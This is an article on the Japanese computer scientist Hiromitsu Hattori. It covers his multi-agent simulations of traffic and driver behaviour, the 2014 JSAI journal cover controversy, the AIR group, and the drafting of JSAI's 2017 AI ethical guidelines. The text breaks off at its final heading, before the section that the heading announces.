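# Hiromitsu Hattori: research on multi-agent simulation and work on AI ethics in Japan

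## Education, posts and the simulation of drivers, to 2014

Hiromitsu Hattori (服部宏充), a professor at Ritsumeikan University's College of Information Science and Engineering, is a computer scientist who builds simulations of traffic, cities and social rules. Hattori also works on the ethics of artificial intelligence and sat on the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) when it wrote its 2017 ethical guidelines.

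Nearly all of Hattori's technical work is based on agents, programs that perceive their surroundings and choose their own actions, by rules or by learned behaviour. To explain this autonomy, Kitamura, in the introductory text *マルチエージェントによる分散協調問題解決*, compares an ordinary software object to a cell or organ, which cannot live outside a body, and an agent to a whole organism. In a multi-agent system, several agents act on, compete with or cooperate with one another. A multi-agent simulation models a society or city in this way, with one agent for each person or vehicle, and the overall pattern arises from the agents' behaviour.

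A simple multi-agent simulation of traffic might have ten cars entering a one-lane road. Each car is an agent with two rules: drive at its preferred speed, and slow down when the car ahead is close. If the first driver prefers 40 km/h and the other nine prefer 60, the nine soon form a queue behind the first, although neither rule is about queues. With a second lane and a rule for overtaking, the queue dissolves, provided the cars leave each other enough room to pull out.

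### Degrees and posts

researchmap's *Hiromitsu Hattori*, a profile in a Japanese directory of researchers, lists a doctorate in engineering from Nagoya Institute of Technology but gives neither its year nor the title of the thesis. The years come from a biographical note on an aggregator website, which dates Hattori's first two degrees from the institute to 1999 and 2001 and the doctorate to 2004. According to the same note, Hattori then held a research fellowship of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public research funder, and spent periods at Liverpool and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The dates of the fellowship, April 2004 to March 2007, match an entry in researchmap. The stays abroad rest on the aggregator alone.

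Hattori was an assistant professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Informatics from April 2007 to March 2014, and became an associate professor at Ritsumeikan in 2014. KAKEN's *Hattori Hiromitsu*, an entry in the database of Japan's main public research grants (KAKENHI), lists Hattori as a full professor at Ritsumeikan from 2020. For 2016, the entry lists Hattori both as an associate professor at Ritsumeikan and as an assistant professor at Kyoto. The Kyoto listing is probably left over from a Kyoto project on language services that ran from 2012 to 2016, since researchmap gives March 2014 as the end of the Kyoto post.

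### Agents that bid and bargain

Hattori first worked on agents that trade. Toramatsu Shintani's laboratory in Nagoya developed programs that negotiate for their users. Its page on support for auction bidding, *エージェントによるオークション入札支援*, lists two 2001 papers that Hattori wrote with Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shintani. The papers are about how an agent with a limited budget should bid in a series of auctions. Under their assumption of quasi-linear utility, the agent's gain is the value of what it wins minus the money it pays.

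With a fixed budget, what an agent spends in one auction limits what it can spend in later ones. Suppose an agent has 10 coins and wants item A, worth 8 to its user, and then item B, worth 9. If A sells for 6 and B for 5, the agent cannot afford both. Buying A brings a gain of 2 and waiting for B a gain of 4, so the agent should let A go, even though A is a bargain. The 2001 papers used dynamic programming, a method that solves a chain of decisions starting from the last. The agent first works out what each possible amount of leftover money would be worth in the last auction, then uses those values to decide how much to bid in the auction before it, and so on back to the first.

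Other early papers dealt with agents that must agree with one another. The bibliography page *Hiromitsu Hattori* includes a 2001 paper on forming coalitions through argumentation-based negotiation, in which agents exchange reasons as well as offers. By 2003 Hattori was applying a combinatorial auction to coalition formation. In such an auction, participants bid on bundles and the auctioneer accepts the compatible set of bids with the highest total, which determines which agents are grouped together.

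Hattori's 2007 paper addressed bargaining between several parties over issues that depend on one another. Fujita (2011), in *Automated Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocols for Highly Nonlinear Utility Space*, a later thesis from the same institute, explains why this is difficult. When issues are independent, each party's satisfaction has a single peak, and the negotiators can settle the issues one at a time. Real issues often interact. A hire car, for example, is worth a lot with a hotel in the hills but almost nothing with a hotel beside the station. Satisfaction then has many peaks, and a deal that no small change can improve may still be far from the best one. The agents also can't check every deal, because ten issues with ten options each allow ten billion contracts. The 2007 paper used "iterative narrowing", which shrinks the range of possible agreements round by round.

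### Participatory simulation in Kyoto

In Kyoto, Hattori joined a group that wanted agents to behave like particular people, whereas a bargaining agent pursues preferences that its designer has written down. Toru Ishida was then leading a 2006–2008 project on participatory design with very large multi-agent systems. The group used participatory modelling, in which real people take part in a simulation and researchers build agents from the participants' recorded behaviour and their explanations of it.

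Evacuation training was an early application. Trainees learning to direct a crowd need one whose members react differently from each other. Murakami, Sugimoto and Ishida (2006) therefore let users operate agents in a simulation and gave each agent its own combination of rules, based on how its user had operated it. The work on evacuation continued after Hattori arrived. KAKEN's Japanese-language entry, *服部 宏充*, lists a 2008 journal article by Yuu Nakajima, Hattori, Ishida and two others on extending evacuation-guidance experiments with a multi-agent system, and a demonstration of an evacuation guide system at a conference in Portugal the same year. Such experiments use simulated evacuees because volunteers can rarely make up a realistic crowd.

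The group also used an online game for experiments. In Hanoi in 2008, it presented a platform for participatory simulation through network games. In Nagoya a year later, it presented the environment gumonji/Q, which its makers described as a network game "empowered by agents". Human players and programs could take part in the same simulated world, and the players did not have to come to a laboratory. Shohei Yamane, Hattori and others published a journal article on the environment in 2011.

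### How a driver becomes a set of rules

The group took participatory modelling furthest in its work on driving. *Learning Driver's Model Using Hypothetical Reasoning* (Tanaka, Nakajima and Ishida, 2007) presented a first version of this work, without Hattori. *Modeling Individual Driving Behavior for Multiagent Traffic Simulation* (Tanaka, Nakajima and colleagues, 2008) gave a fuller account, with Hattori as the third of four authors. They began by asking how city traffic would change as the population aged. Most traffic simulations of the time modelled every driver identically, so they could not show the effect of a change in the mix of drivers.

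From 2009 to 2011 Hattori held a grant for young scientists, worth 4.29 million yen. Its final report, *Research on human behavior modeling for massively multi-agent traffic simulation* (2012), is the best single account of the work in Hattori's own words. Hattori wrote that earlier researchers had left out individual traits and studied what emerges when large numbers of simple, identical agents interact. People in the real world are not uniform, and Hattori described the project as taking exactly the opposite approach.

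The method begins by recording how a participant drives. The participant sits in the driver's seat of a real car in front of a large screen and drives an 11-kilometre virtual road with curves and slopes. The simulator, which belonged to a laboratory at Osaka University, logs the time, the distance covered, the speed, and how far the driver presses the accelerator and brake, from 0 to 100 per cent. Researchers with a background in traffic engineering then search the log for informative changes in speed or accelerator use.

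Interviewers then ask the participant about those places, showing screenshots of the drive and graphs of the log as reminders. The questions cover what the participant was looking at and why, what they recognised there, how they judged or felt about it, and why they chose the action. One participant answered that they were looking at the road ahead, that a curve was coming and the shape of the road beyond it was hard to see, and that they acted to prepare for it.

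From such answers the researchers write rules with a condition and an action. Tanaka and colleagues list 14 main ones, among them:

- Rule 1: if you are above your desired cruising speed, release the accelerator.
- Rule 6: if you are on a curve, release the accelerator.
- Rule 12: if you are on an uphill stretch, press the accelerator.

They describe the drive moment by moment in the same logical notation: a curve is in sight, the car is on a slope, it is accelerating, it is above the desired speed, and the driver lets go of the pedal.

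A driver model consists of the rules that a person uses and their order of priority. When several rules apply at once, the agent follows the one with the highest priority. The researchers find the model by hypothetical reasoning, which looks for assumptions that would explain an observation. The program goes through the log in order of time and changes the model only when the driver does something new. It then searches the driver's current rules for one that applies at that moment and prescribes the new action, and moves it above every other rule that also applied. If the driver has no such rule yet, the program searches the whole pool of rules and adds a suitable one, again with top priority. If the pool has no suitable rule, the procedure fails.

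Two drivers with similar rules can therefore behave differently. On a climb, a driver who is already going faster than they like meets the conditions of both rule 1 and rule 12. The model of one participant, who cared about a steady speed, ranks rule 1 above rule 12, so the agent eases off the accelerator. The model of another, who responded mainly to the shape of the road, reverses that order, so the agent keeps pressing the accelerator above the desired 105 km/h.

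Tanaka and colleagues let two such agents drive the virtual road. The steady-speed agent stayed close to its 85 km/h. The other's speed varied widely and rose steeply between the second and third kilometres, where the road climbs. The researchers had to set upper and lower limits to keep the agents' speeds realistic. Both published models of drivers who followed the road's shape also rank a pair of rules in both directions, for instance rule 6 above rule 12 and rule 12 above rule 6. This is at best a tie, which a procedure that picks the highest rule cannot break. On an uphill curve, one of these rules calls for releasing the accelerator and the other for pressing it.

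### What the driver models reproduced

In interviews, people often cannot say why they did something. Hattori, Nakajima and Ishida (2011), in *Learning From Humans*, made this their main problem. They note that drivers often act without intention and sometimes have no logical reason for what they do, so a model built only from a person's own explanations will lack rules. They filled the gaps with knowledge from other drivers. Since this might lose the individuality the models were meant to capture, they compared the driving of the hybrid models with that of the people they represented, and found that the two correlated reasonably well.

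The grant report, which lists the article among its results, gives the figures. Hattori collected runs from 36 participants, each of whom drove the 11-kilometre road alone, and derived 12 rules from them that a traffic expert would recognise as characteristic and that could be formalised. For some drivers the correlation between model and log exceeded 0.9, and Hattori judged that these models controlled speed almost as the drivers had. For others it was around 0.6. Hattori attributed the lower values to drivers who changed speed very often. The models reproduced their frequent use of the accelerator but not exactly how their speed varied over time.

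These results are encouraging for so few rules, but they support a narrower claim than a correlation of 0.9 suggests. The report does not show how the models' fit varied across the 36 participants. Correlation also measures whether two curves rise and fall together, so an agent that drove 20 km/h too fast throughout could still score perfectly. The 2008 agents drove on the same course from which the researchers had derived their rules, so the results show that a few ranked rules can sum up a drive. Predicting how the same person would drive on a new road would be a harder test.

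Hattori had begun the research to find out how older and younger drivers differ and to build models that reproduce the difference, but reported that the method had not achieved this. Hattori could not tell whether the cause was insufficient data, the choice of participants, or the division into old and young. Insufficient data is hard to rule out, because splitting 36 people by age and then by driving style leaves only a few drivers in each group.

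The group also tried data that did not come from a simulator. Hattori, Nakajima and colleagues (2009) used traffic logs in *Extracting Driver's Decision Making Models from Traffic Log Data*, and Kingetsu and Hattori (2012) used accelerometers in *Analysis of Individual Driving Behaviors Based on Sensor Data* to capture the individual characteristics of a person's driving. Such measurements are easier to gather in quantity than interviews, but they do not record the driver's reasons.

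### From one road to the city of Kyoto

The 14 rules of 2008 concern curves, slopes and the driver's desired speed, and none covers other cars. A city simulation needs drivers who react to one another and software that can run thousands of them. Hattori's group built on MATSim, a toolkit from the technical universities of Berlin and Zurich that could already simulate the traffic of all Switzerland. In MATSim each vehicle was a separate agent with its own route, but Hattori found that the toolkit could not represent individual ways of driving. The group therefore wrote a module that decides how each agent drives from moment to moment, and connected it to MATSim's route planning.

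Yamane, Hattori and colleagues (2010), in *Massive Multiagent-based Urban Traffic Simulation with Intricate Behavior Models*, describe how driving behavior and route choice affect each other in the simulation. Each simulated day, every agent plans the best route using travel times from previous days. The agents then drive, steering, accelerating and braking in response to the cars around them. Their driving produces new average travel times for every road, which the agents use to plan the next day's routes.

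For this study the group did not use the drivers from the interviews. To keep the analysis clear, Yamane and colleagues chose simple textbook rules, in which an agent changes its speed in proportion to the difference between the speed of the car in front and its own:

change in speed = A × (speed of the car in front − own speed)

The constant A sets how sharply the agent reacts. Fast agents preferred a speed of 8 metres per second and slow ones 4. Cautious agents had a small A and began to adjust 40 metres behind the next car, while aggressive ones had a large A and began only at 20 metres. Combining these settings gave four types of driver.

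The group enlarged the road network in stages. The first experiment put 100 agents on a straight two-lane road of 2 kilometres. When cars set off 2 seconds apart, fast drivers got stuck behind slow ones and both travelled at nearly the same speed. When cars set off 12 seconds apart, the fast drivers could overtake and kept their preferred speed. In the second experiment, 200 agents chose each day among three routes of equal length. They first crowded onto the route with the most fast drivers and slowed one another down. They then gradually moved to the other routes, and after some weeks of simulated time they were spread evenly over all three.

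The third experiment used the real street network of Kyoto and about 40,000 trips through the city centre, generated from a travel survey from the year 2000. On the first day the agents took the shortest route, and some streets filled up while others stayed empty. Over 200 simulated days the number of cars on each main street settled at a level proportional to its number of lanes. Yamane and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of drivers. If all agents drove alike, they argue, a street's average speed would not fall until it was full, and agents would have no reason to leave a busy street for a quiet one. The explanation fits the two smaller experiments, but the group did not check the settled numbers against counts of real cars. Their stated next step is to create more realistic drivers with the interview method.

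Hattori tried to compare the simulation with real events. In October 2007, Kyoto held a street trial to help build agreement on a plan to make the centre pleasant to walk in. Hattori simulated similar changes, turning main roads into transit malls, which favour public transport and pedestrians over cars, and closing historic lanes to vehicles. Traffic in the simulation grew on the same main roads as in the trial. But the simulation also produced several effects that nobody had observed in the streets, and Hattori concluded that the validity of the model, or of the simulation as a whole, was still uncertain. The match on a few roads is weak support in any case, because cars that cannot use one street would move to others under almost any model of driving.

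Before leaving Kyoto, Hattori applied the approach to electricity. A grant for 2012 and 2013 funded simulations to predict the effects of introducing renewable energy. In 2013, Hattori and a co-author presented a study of how individual power use and total consumption affect each other. The group had earlier studied the same question for drivers and traffic.

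## From a disputed journal cover to research on AI and society, 2014 to 2019

In January 2014, shortly before Hattori left Kyoto for Ritsumeikan, JSAI relaunched its journal with a new name and design. The first cover showed a young woman holding a broom, with a thick cable plugged into her back. Critics called it sexist, and the society apologised. Hattori's earliest known publication on ethics, a joint paper from 2015, is a study of this dispute. Hattori did most of the later work on AI and society with the same colleagues.

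### The cover and the society's answer

The editors wanted to reach people outside the field. In the issue's preface, *Announcement on name change and new cover design*, Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) reasoned that most people have no interest in a learned society but are curious about artificial intelligence. They therefore changed the journal's title from *Journal of JSAI* to *Artificial Intelligence*. They also held an open online competition for the cover, which brought in about 100 designs in four weeks. In the vote that followed, the woman with the cable won easily among the editorial board and the general public and came second among the society's directors.

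The two editors worried about whether the design suited a scholarly journal and what past presidents and current members would think, but they decided that an eye-catching cover would win the society new readers. They explained in the preface that the theme was AI in everyday life and that the figure was a vacuum cleaner that had become intelligent, which is why it had a cable. Anyone who had not read the preface saw a woman cleaning.

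*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a journal article on Japanese AI policy, recounts the criticism, drawing partly on a book by the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson. Robertson read the picture as equating women with housework, and the book in the figure's other hand as implying that learning distracts working women from their tasks. People on social media also saw the choice as a sign that men dominated the society and its leadership. According to the article, the editorial board picked the winner of a competition among members. The editors' own account, which describes a public vote, is closer to the events and probably more reliable on this point.

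The society published its apology on 9 January 2014 under the names of the chief editor and the deputy. According to the AFP report *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014), the society said it had not meant to discriminate against women. It acknowledged that the cover could be taken to mean that women should clean, and regretted that, as a public academic body, it had not considered the matter more carefully. It added that artificial intelligence is hard to draw because it has no physical form. The journal sold no more than 3,500 copies an issue, but the controversy reached a much wider audience. A post on the SIGCIS mailing list for historians of computing, *public controversy re cover of an AI journal*, cited coverage by the BBC, AFP and the newspaper Asahi Shimbun.

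JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 2 (March. 2014)* (2014) lists three articles about the dispute in the journal's next issue. One examined the arguments from the standpoint of visual representation studies, another mined tweets for opinions about the cover, and the third, by Hirotaka Osawa, discussed how artificial intelligence should be given human form. A year later, Osawa (2015) gave the society's members a summary of the opinions and arguments in *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Meanwhile, Arisa Ema, a JSAI member who studies the relations between science, technology and society, persuaded the society to set up an ethics committee.

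The sources found do not show that Hattori helped choose the cover or held an editorial post at the journal at the time. Hattori may still have been an ordinary member of the editorial board, since the preface names only the two people who wrote it. Hattori had worked with one of the two editors, Satoshi Kurihara. KAKEN lists a 2013 article on simulation in agent research that they wrote together for the same journal.

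### A lesson about missing dialogue

Ema, Osawa, Hattori and the sociologist Naonori Akiya wrote *Ethics and Social Responsibility* (2015), a six-page case study of the dispute, for an international conference on human-computer interaction. They argue that the case implies a lack of dialogue and collaboration between AI researchers and scholars in the social sciences and humanities, and that this lack may damage the public's view of AI research in the long run. They offer the Japanese case as a warning to researchers elsewhere who design how people and computers interact.

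The paper's references place it in the traditions of value sensitive design and responsible research and innovation. In the first, designers consider the values a product will affect while they can still change the product. In the second, which has been promoted in European science policy, researchers involve the public in deciding what to develop and for what purpose. The four also cite a 1992 conference paper titled "Sociologists can be surprisingly useful in interactive systems design".

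The way the society chose its cover partly supports their diagnosis. The editors had consulted the public, who liked the design. But a vote counts how many people prefer each entry without recording why others would object, so a larger poll might have produced the same winner. A scholar of visual representation could have raised the objection before the issue went to print, but JSAI invited that kind of analysis only afterwards.

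But a single case cannot show that missing dialogue was the main cause. A board with more women might also have rejected the design, as comments on social media suggest. The paper's abstract also discusses harm to the reputation of AI research, whereas critics had objected to the cover's portrayal of women. Better contact with other disciplines could help with both problems, but an academic society concerned mainly with its reputation may only try to explain itself better.

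### AIR and Ema's project

Ema also co-founded AIR (Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility), a standing group for such contact. It began in 2014 as a study group on artificial intelligence and society, according to a speaker's profile from the Tokyo Forum 2019. On its page *Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility*, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funder, describes the group's later project, which aimed to build a platform from the bottom up, free of biases from business interests or fixed policy positions. Experts and other interested people would form temporary networks around particular topics.

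Because the structure was so loose, the joint papers are the best guide to who took part. The 2015 case study had four authors, a 2016 survey article had twelve, and a 2017 conference paper had sixteen. Besides Ema, Osawa, Akiya and Hattori, the regular co-authors included Ryutaro Ichise of the National Institute of Informatics and Nobutsugu Kanzaki, who later led a philosophy project at Nanzan University on the ethics of cities. There is no record of how Hattori came to join.

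A grant listed in KAKEN as *Dialogue Platform and Value Synthesis for AI Ethics and Systems* supported the group's early work. Ema led the project from April 2015 to March 2017, with Akiya and Hattori as co-investigators. It received 3.25 million yen, less than Hattori had received for the driver models. The grant fell under the sociology and history of science, which is unusual for a simulation researcher.

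The project aimed to bring AI researchers into regular discussion with scholars from the humanities and social sciences, with specialists in science communication and policy as go-betweens. It also aimed to find out what these groups and others valued, and what they thought the norms and institutions around AI should be. The team used a questionnaire for the second aim and also visited a workplace where robots were already in use.

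Of the 15 presentations that KAKEN lists for the project, Ema gave eight, Akiya five and Hattori two. Hattori is also an author of four of the six journal and conference papers, always with Ema and Osawa among the co-authors. The two talks are the only results of the project under Hattori's name alone.

Hattori gave two talks at Tohoku University in Sendai in 2015. The first, on 25 April, was "AI技術に基づく社会システムデザインの可能性" (the potential of designing social systems based on AI technology). It was part of a workshop on how philosophy and sociology could collaborate with AI research, held at the annual meeting of Japan's association for applied philosophy. Ritsumeikan's database of researchers lists the talk as special or invited. The second, on 21 November, was "人工知能が浸透する社会を作る" (making a society that artificial intelligence pervades), given for the Japanese society for science and technology studies.

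The record consists only of titles, dates and venues, so it can't show what Hattori argued or whether Hattori discussed the risks. The first title resembles that of an earlier talk. In October 2011, according to KAKEN, Hattori and four co-authors spoke to agent researchers about social system design based on multi-agent simulation. The 2015 title has "AI technology" in place of "multi-agent simulation", and the audience was philosophers. Hattori seems to have brought an existing research interest to the new group. The first and second titles both present a society with AI in it as something to design or make, as a builder of simulations might see it.

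### Which tasks to entrust to machines

The team published its questionnaire survey in two articles in 2016, each with twelve authors. The English article, *Future relations between humans and artificial intelligence*, appeared in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. The Japanese article appeared in a journal of information management. Its English title begins "Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention", and the rest is about how far people could entrust these tasks to artificial intelligence. Hattori had already simulated drivers and evacuations, so he had experience with two of the three areas. The record doesn't show which of the twelve wrote which questions.

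KAKEN's *2016 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* describes the survey as being about "intelligent machines and systems". The respondents were AI researchers, scholars in the humanities and social sciences, policy specialists, people who write or edit science fiction and similar work, people in the media, and members of the public. On the results, the report states only that the survey showed differences in how the groups thought. It gives no sample size or percentages, and does not state which group was most willing to hand over which task.

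According to the same report, the team based the survey on the network it had built in the project's first year, so at least some of the specialists probably came through people the team already knew. This is a sensible way to reach science fiction editors or policy experts, since there is no complete list of them to sample from at random, but it limits what the answers can show.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 AI researchers would let a machine drive, compared with 40 of 100 members of the public. The 20-point gap among those 200 people may differ from the gap between all researchers and the public. Researchers who answer a questionnaire from an ethics project may be more cautious than colleagues who ignore it, and members of the public who answer may be keener on technology than those who don't. In that case the real gap would be wider than 20 points. If the researchers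 were mostly men and the public sample was half women, part of the gap could also come from sex rather than profession.

A survey of this kind is better at showing the range of opinion and giving people who disagree something specific to discuss, which was close to its purpose. The team concludes in its report that making values visible through surveys and interviews is not enough, and that more people must be able to join the discussion while a technology is still being developed.

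The answers are also poor evidence of what the same groups would entrust to a machine now, because respondents in the mid-2010s would have had the systems of that time in mind. Matsuo and Kurihara's examples of the AI that people were talking about in early 2014 included IBM's Watson, Apple's Siri and programs that played shogi or go.

### From a robot hotel to a dispute over data

People answering a questionnaire may have to imagine working with machines, so the team also visited the Henn na Hotel ("strange hotel") at the Huis Ten Bosch theme park in Sasebo, where robots already did part of the work. KAKEN describes the visit as interview research. The team considered how introducing robots changes the working environment and what managers, employees and guests expect from the service. These questions go beyond whether robots replace staff, since a job can change without disappearing.

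AIR wrote the first account of the visit, which appeared in a Japanese computing magazine in 2016 with a subtitle about a workplace that keeps changing. In 2017 Osawa, Ema, Hattori and five others presented a two-page paper, *What is Real Risk and Benefit on Work with Robots?*, at a conference on human-robot interaction, and the same eight published a second conference paper that year. Studying one hotel can reveal kinds of change that a questionnaire would miss, but it is a weak guide to hotels in general, because guests in a theme park may choose a robot hotel for the robots and forgive faults that would annoy a business traveller.

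From November 2016, JST funded AIR's further work, which included software for group discussion. The project's tasks included collecting cases in which people's values conflict over information technology. Its annual report for 2017 records interviews about AI in farming and about service robots. According to the report, AIR also discussed the conflict of values in the "fan fiction paper incident", a 2017 dispute over Ritsumeikan researchers' use of fan fiction posted online as data, and wrote up the analysis as a paper. No source links Hattori to the research that caused the dispute.

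The resulting paper is almost certainly *Clarifying Privacy, Property, and Power*, subtitled as a case study of a value conflict between communities. The following year's report to JST lists it among the project's accepted papers. Proceedings of the IEEE, a leading engineering journal, published it online in 2018, and a bibliography of Hattori's papers dates the final version to 2019. Ema is the first of its eleven authors and Hattori is the sixth.

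The three nouns in the title fit such a dispute well. Fan writers often publish under pen names for readers who share their tastes, and may not expect a university to study their stories, even on an open website. Their stories borrow characters that belong to someone else, which complicates any claim to own the stories. Researchers can decide what to collect and publish before the writers hear of it. The problem was also closer to AI researchers' daily work than the journal cover had been, because it concerned the data they used.

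## The JSAI ethics committee and its 2017 guidelines

JSAI formed an ethics committee in 2014, the year of the cover dispute, and adopted the committee's ethical guidelines in February 2017. Hattori was one of the committee's nine members when it published its first draft, and sat on the panel at a public debate about the final text. Hattori's few sentences there are the only statement on AI ethics found so far in Hattori's own words.

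### The nine members

According to JSAI's detailed report in Japanese, *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」* (2017), the committee's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, said at that debate that the society had set up the committee under its then president, Hitoshi Matsubara, because AI was attracting more public attention. Matsuo, who was editing the journal when the cover appeared, did not mention it. At least one person who submitted comments for the debate still saw the dispute over the cover as the committee's origin.

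In slides from June 2016, the committee described its mission as clarifying the good and bad effects of AI on society, sharing the results and discussing them. The slides list nine members. Five were AI researchers: Matsuo and Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo, Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics, and Hattori. Hori and Nishida were former presidents of the society. Arisa Ema was the sixth academic. The other three worked outside universities: Satoshi Hase, a novelist who writes science fiction about AI in the near future, Makoto Shiono, a management consultant with a law degree, and Katsue Nagakura, a science writer and former newspaper reporter.

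The committee's novelist and journalist knew something about how AI looks to people outside the field, which the editors had misjudged in 2014. But the committee had no ethicist or legal scholar. People who commented before the 2017 debate asked for both, and pointed out that a similar project at the IEEE, an international association of engineers, drew on a wider range of people.

### The joint article of 2016

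All nine members jointly wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* for the society's journal in September 2016 (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016). They state in a footnote that it presents views on which the committee had largely agreed. The article is therefore good evidence of the committee's position, which Hattori publicly supported, but it does not show who contributed which idea.

The nine cover the risks of AI itself, the conduct of its developers and users, its effects on work and education, and legal questions. Most of the experts on the committee doubted that AI itself was a danger, because in 2016 nobody knew how to build a system that could improve itself. They took some technical failures more seriously, such as a system that pursues a badly specified goal.

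They considered human misuse a more immediate risk. In July 2016, police in Dallas had killed a suspect with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. The nine also worried about programs that converse well enough to get people to buy things, commit crimes or fall in love. Their first response was a code of ethics for people who work on AI.

According to the notes on the authors, the public reaction to the journal cover made Hattori interested in the relation between AI and society, and Hattori then founded AIR with like-minded colleagues. The notes also confirm Hattori's research visits to Liverpool and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

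The committee had described its work in the same journal in 2015. Hattori may also have co-authored that article, but the 2016 reference list gives its authors only as "Matsuo and others".

### From ten articles to nine

The committee had first tried to define AI ethics. Matsuo said it discussed the question many times without reaching a conclusion, and that its members found it hard to agree even on what AI was. They decided to start with the ethics of researchers. According to the slides, this was also a tactical choice. The committee feared that, with AI in fashion, someone outside the field would rush out something like "three laws of AI", and it wanted researchers to put forward their own view.

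The committee presented its draft code, which had ten articles, at the society's annual conference on 6 June 2016. The draft applied to everyone who researches or develops AI, and in the preamble they vowed to obey it.

Shun Tutiya, a professor on the panel, argued that AI researchers could not yet speak about the ethics of AI because they had not decided what responsibility they bore for their own results. Tutiya said they needed a code to show that they accepted both the ethics of ordinary citizens and those of a profession. Tutiya assigned four of the ten articles to citizens' ethics (avoiding harm, obeying the law, respecting privacy and being fair) and five to professional ethics, some of which overlapped and needed tidying up. The opening article, on contributing to humanity, was in neither group. Tutiya also advised the committee not to promise what researchers could not do.

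The committee then collected comments online and from ethics specialists and the journal's editors, and produced a revised version in December 2016. In the statement that accompanied the guidelines, Matsuo (2017) describes a smooth process from there to the board's approval. At the debate three months later, Matsuo acknowledged that the members had struggled to agree, that people had objected to the wording, and that the board had once voted the text down. Matsuo gave no date or reason for the vote, but it probably took place between December and February, when the board was commenting on the revised version. JSAI announced the approval on 28 February 2017.

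The committee had merged six of the ten articles into three, kept four and added two, on safety and on AI itself. The approved Japanese text also reorders the articles, so that those on law and harm, privacy, and fairness, which are Tutiya's citizens' ethics, come after the opening article and before the professional duties. No source credits Tutiya with this order, but it closely matches his categories.

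Takeda said that "should" (すべき) was changed to "strive to" (努める) in discussions with the board so that the articles would not be obligations. The two texts show this change in several places. In the draft, researchers had to remove threats to human safety, and people who reported misuse were not to suffer for it. In the final text, members strive to remove the threats and to protect people who report misuse. The draft's vow to obey also became an undertaking to try to act with the guidelines in mind.

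Not all of the wording was softened, however. The draft's preamble said that researchers should act ethically, and the final version says that they must. Members must still respect the law, avoid harming others and warn society of dangers. Most of the weaker verbs concern results that depend partly on other people, such as preventing misuse, where a promise to strive is more honest than a guarantee. That reason does not apply to researchers explaining the limits of their systems, which is within their power. The draft made this a duty, but the final text states only that members do it.

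The final text dropped some of the draft's commitments. Under the draft, researchers who harmed someone by accident should repair or at least reduce the damage, and those who discovered misuse had to demand an explanation from the person responsible. The draft also told researchers to enlighten society and correct its mistaken ideas about AI, whereas the final text tells them to listen to society and learn from it.

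### What members undertake

The nine articles, following the Japanese text, are:

1. **Contribution to humanity.** Members serve peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, protect human rights and dignity, respect cultural diversity, and strive to remove threats to human safety.
2. **Law.** They must respect laws, intellectual property and agreements. They must not damage other people's information or property, or use AI with the intention of harming anyone.
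3. **Privacy.** They respect privacy and handle personal information properly.
4. **Fairness.** They recognise that AI can create inequality, take care not to discriminate when developing it, and strive to let everyone use it on equal terms.
5. **Safety.** They attend to safety, control and confidentiality, and strive to inform and caution users.
6. **Integrity.** They make no false or unclear claims and explain the limits and problems of their systems.
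7. **Responsibility to society.** They examine the results of their work and must warn society of potential dangers. They strive to prevent misuse and to protect people who report it.
8. **Dialogue and self-improvement.** They learn from society, help it to understand AI, and keep improving their own abilities.
9. **AI's own compliance.** To become a member of society or something similar, an AI must be able to follow the guidelines as JSAI's members do.

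The English version, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, is stricter than the Japanese. In its preamble, members "undertake and comply with these guidelines", whereas in the Japanese they try to comply. Readers who know only the English will think the society bound its members more tightly than it did. Neither version had any means of enforcement. Matsuo wrote that the society had no pressing plan to check submitted papers or research projects against the guidelines.

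### Article 9 and the problem of responsibility

At the 2017 debate, Ema separated the ethics of researchers, the ethics of developing and using AI, and "ethical AI", meaning machines that behave morally. The English account, JSAI's *【Report】Open Discussion* (2017), records Ema's view that the guidelines are mostly about researchers. Article 9 is the exception. Matsuo explained that it referred to a very advanced AI that someone might build, not to existing systems. Such an AI would have to follow the guidelines, and so would any AI that it built.

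Neither the June draft nor the September article's summary of the code has such a provision, but Matsuo and colleagues report that the committee had already discussed the idea behind it, a legal status for AI as an "artificial person" alongside human beings and companies. Matsuo and colleagues suggest that such persons might compete on safety, as companies compete for profit.

Danit Gal, who represented the IEEE's initiative on AI ethics, praised the society for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, but questioned what Article 9 meant. Gal asked how anyone could hold an AI responsible for its decisions when people write the algorithms and produce the data. Gal saw a double standard in expecting machines to be rational and moral and to bear responsibility as humans do, when no machine can yet bear it. Gal argued that an AI must have duties and responsibilities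 if it is to be a member of society, and that the guidelines did not seem to have considered this.

Matsuo replied that the article was meant to make people ask such questions. Readers would wonder whether an AI could follow ethical guidelines, and might then learn more about the technology and think about what ethics is. Matsuo also referred to Japanese culture, in which stories such as *Astro Boy* have long shown robots living with people. He explained why the committee included the article, but did not say who would be responsible.

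Nishida, who had pushed for Article 9, gave a more practical reason. He said AI would soon make decisions that affect lives, as in automated driving, or property, as in financial trading. Existing law and custom deal with relations between people, so he thought it made sense to give AI a place in society like a company's. The comparison is useful because a company can owe damages although it has no mind. But a company also has assets to pay with and directors who answer for it, and a program would have neither unless the law provided them.

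Gal's objection is weaker against the exact Japanese wording, under which an AI must be able to follow the guidelines to qualify as a member of society. Article 9 does not make today's systems responsible for anything. But if a car's software met all the conditions and the car still injured a pedestrian, the article would not settle whether the software, its maker or the owner should pay. Hase came closer to an answer later in the debate, when he argued that an AI could hardly be a member of society if it could not communicate and account for its actions.

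### Hattori's answer in the public debate

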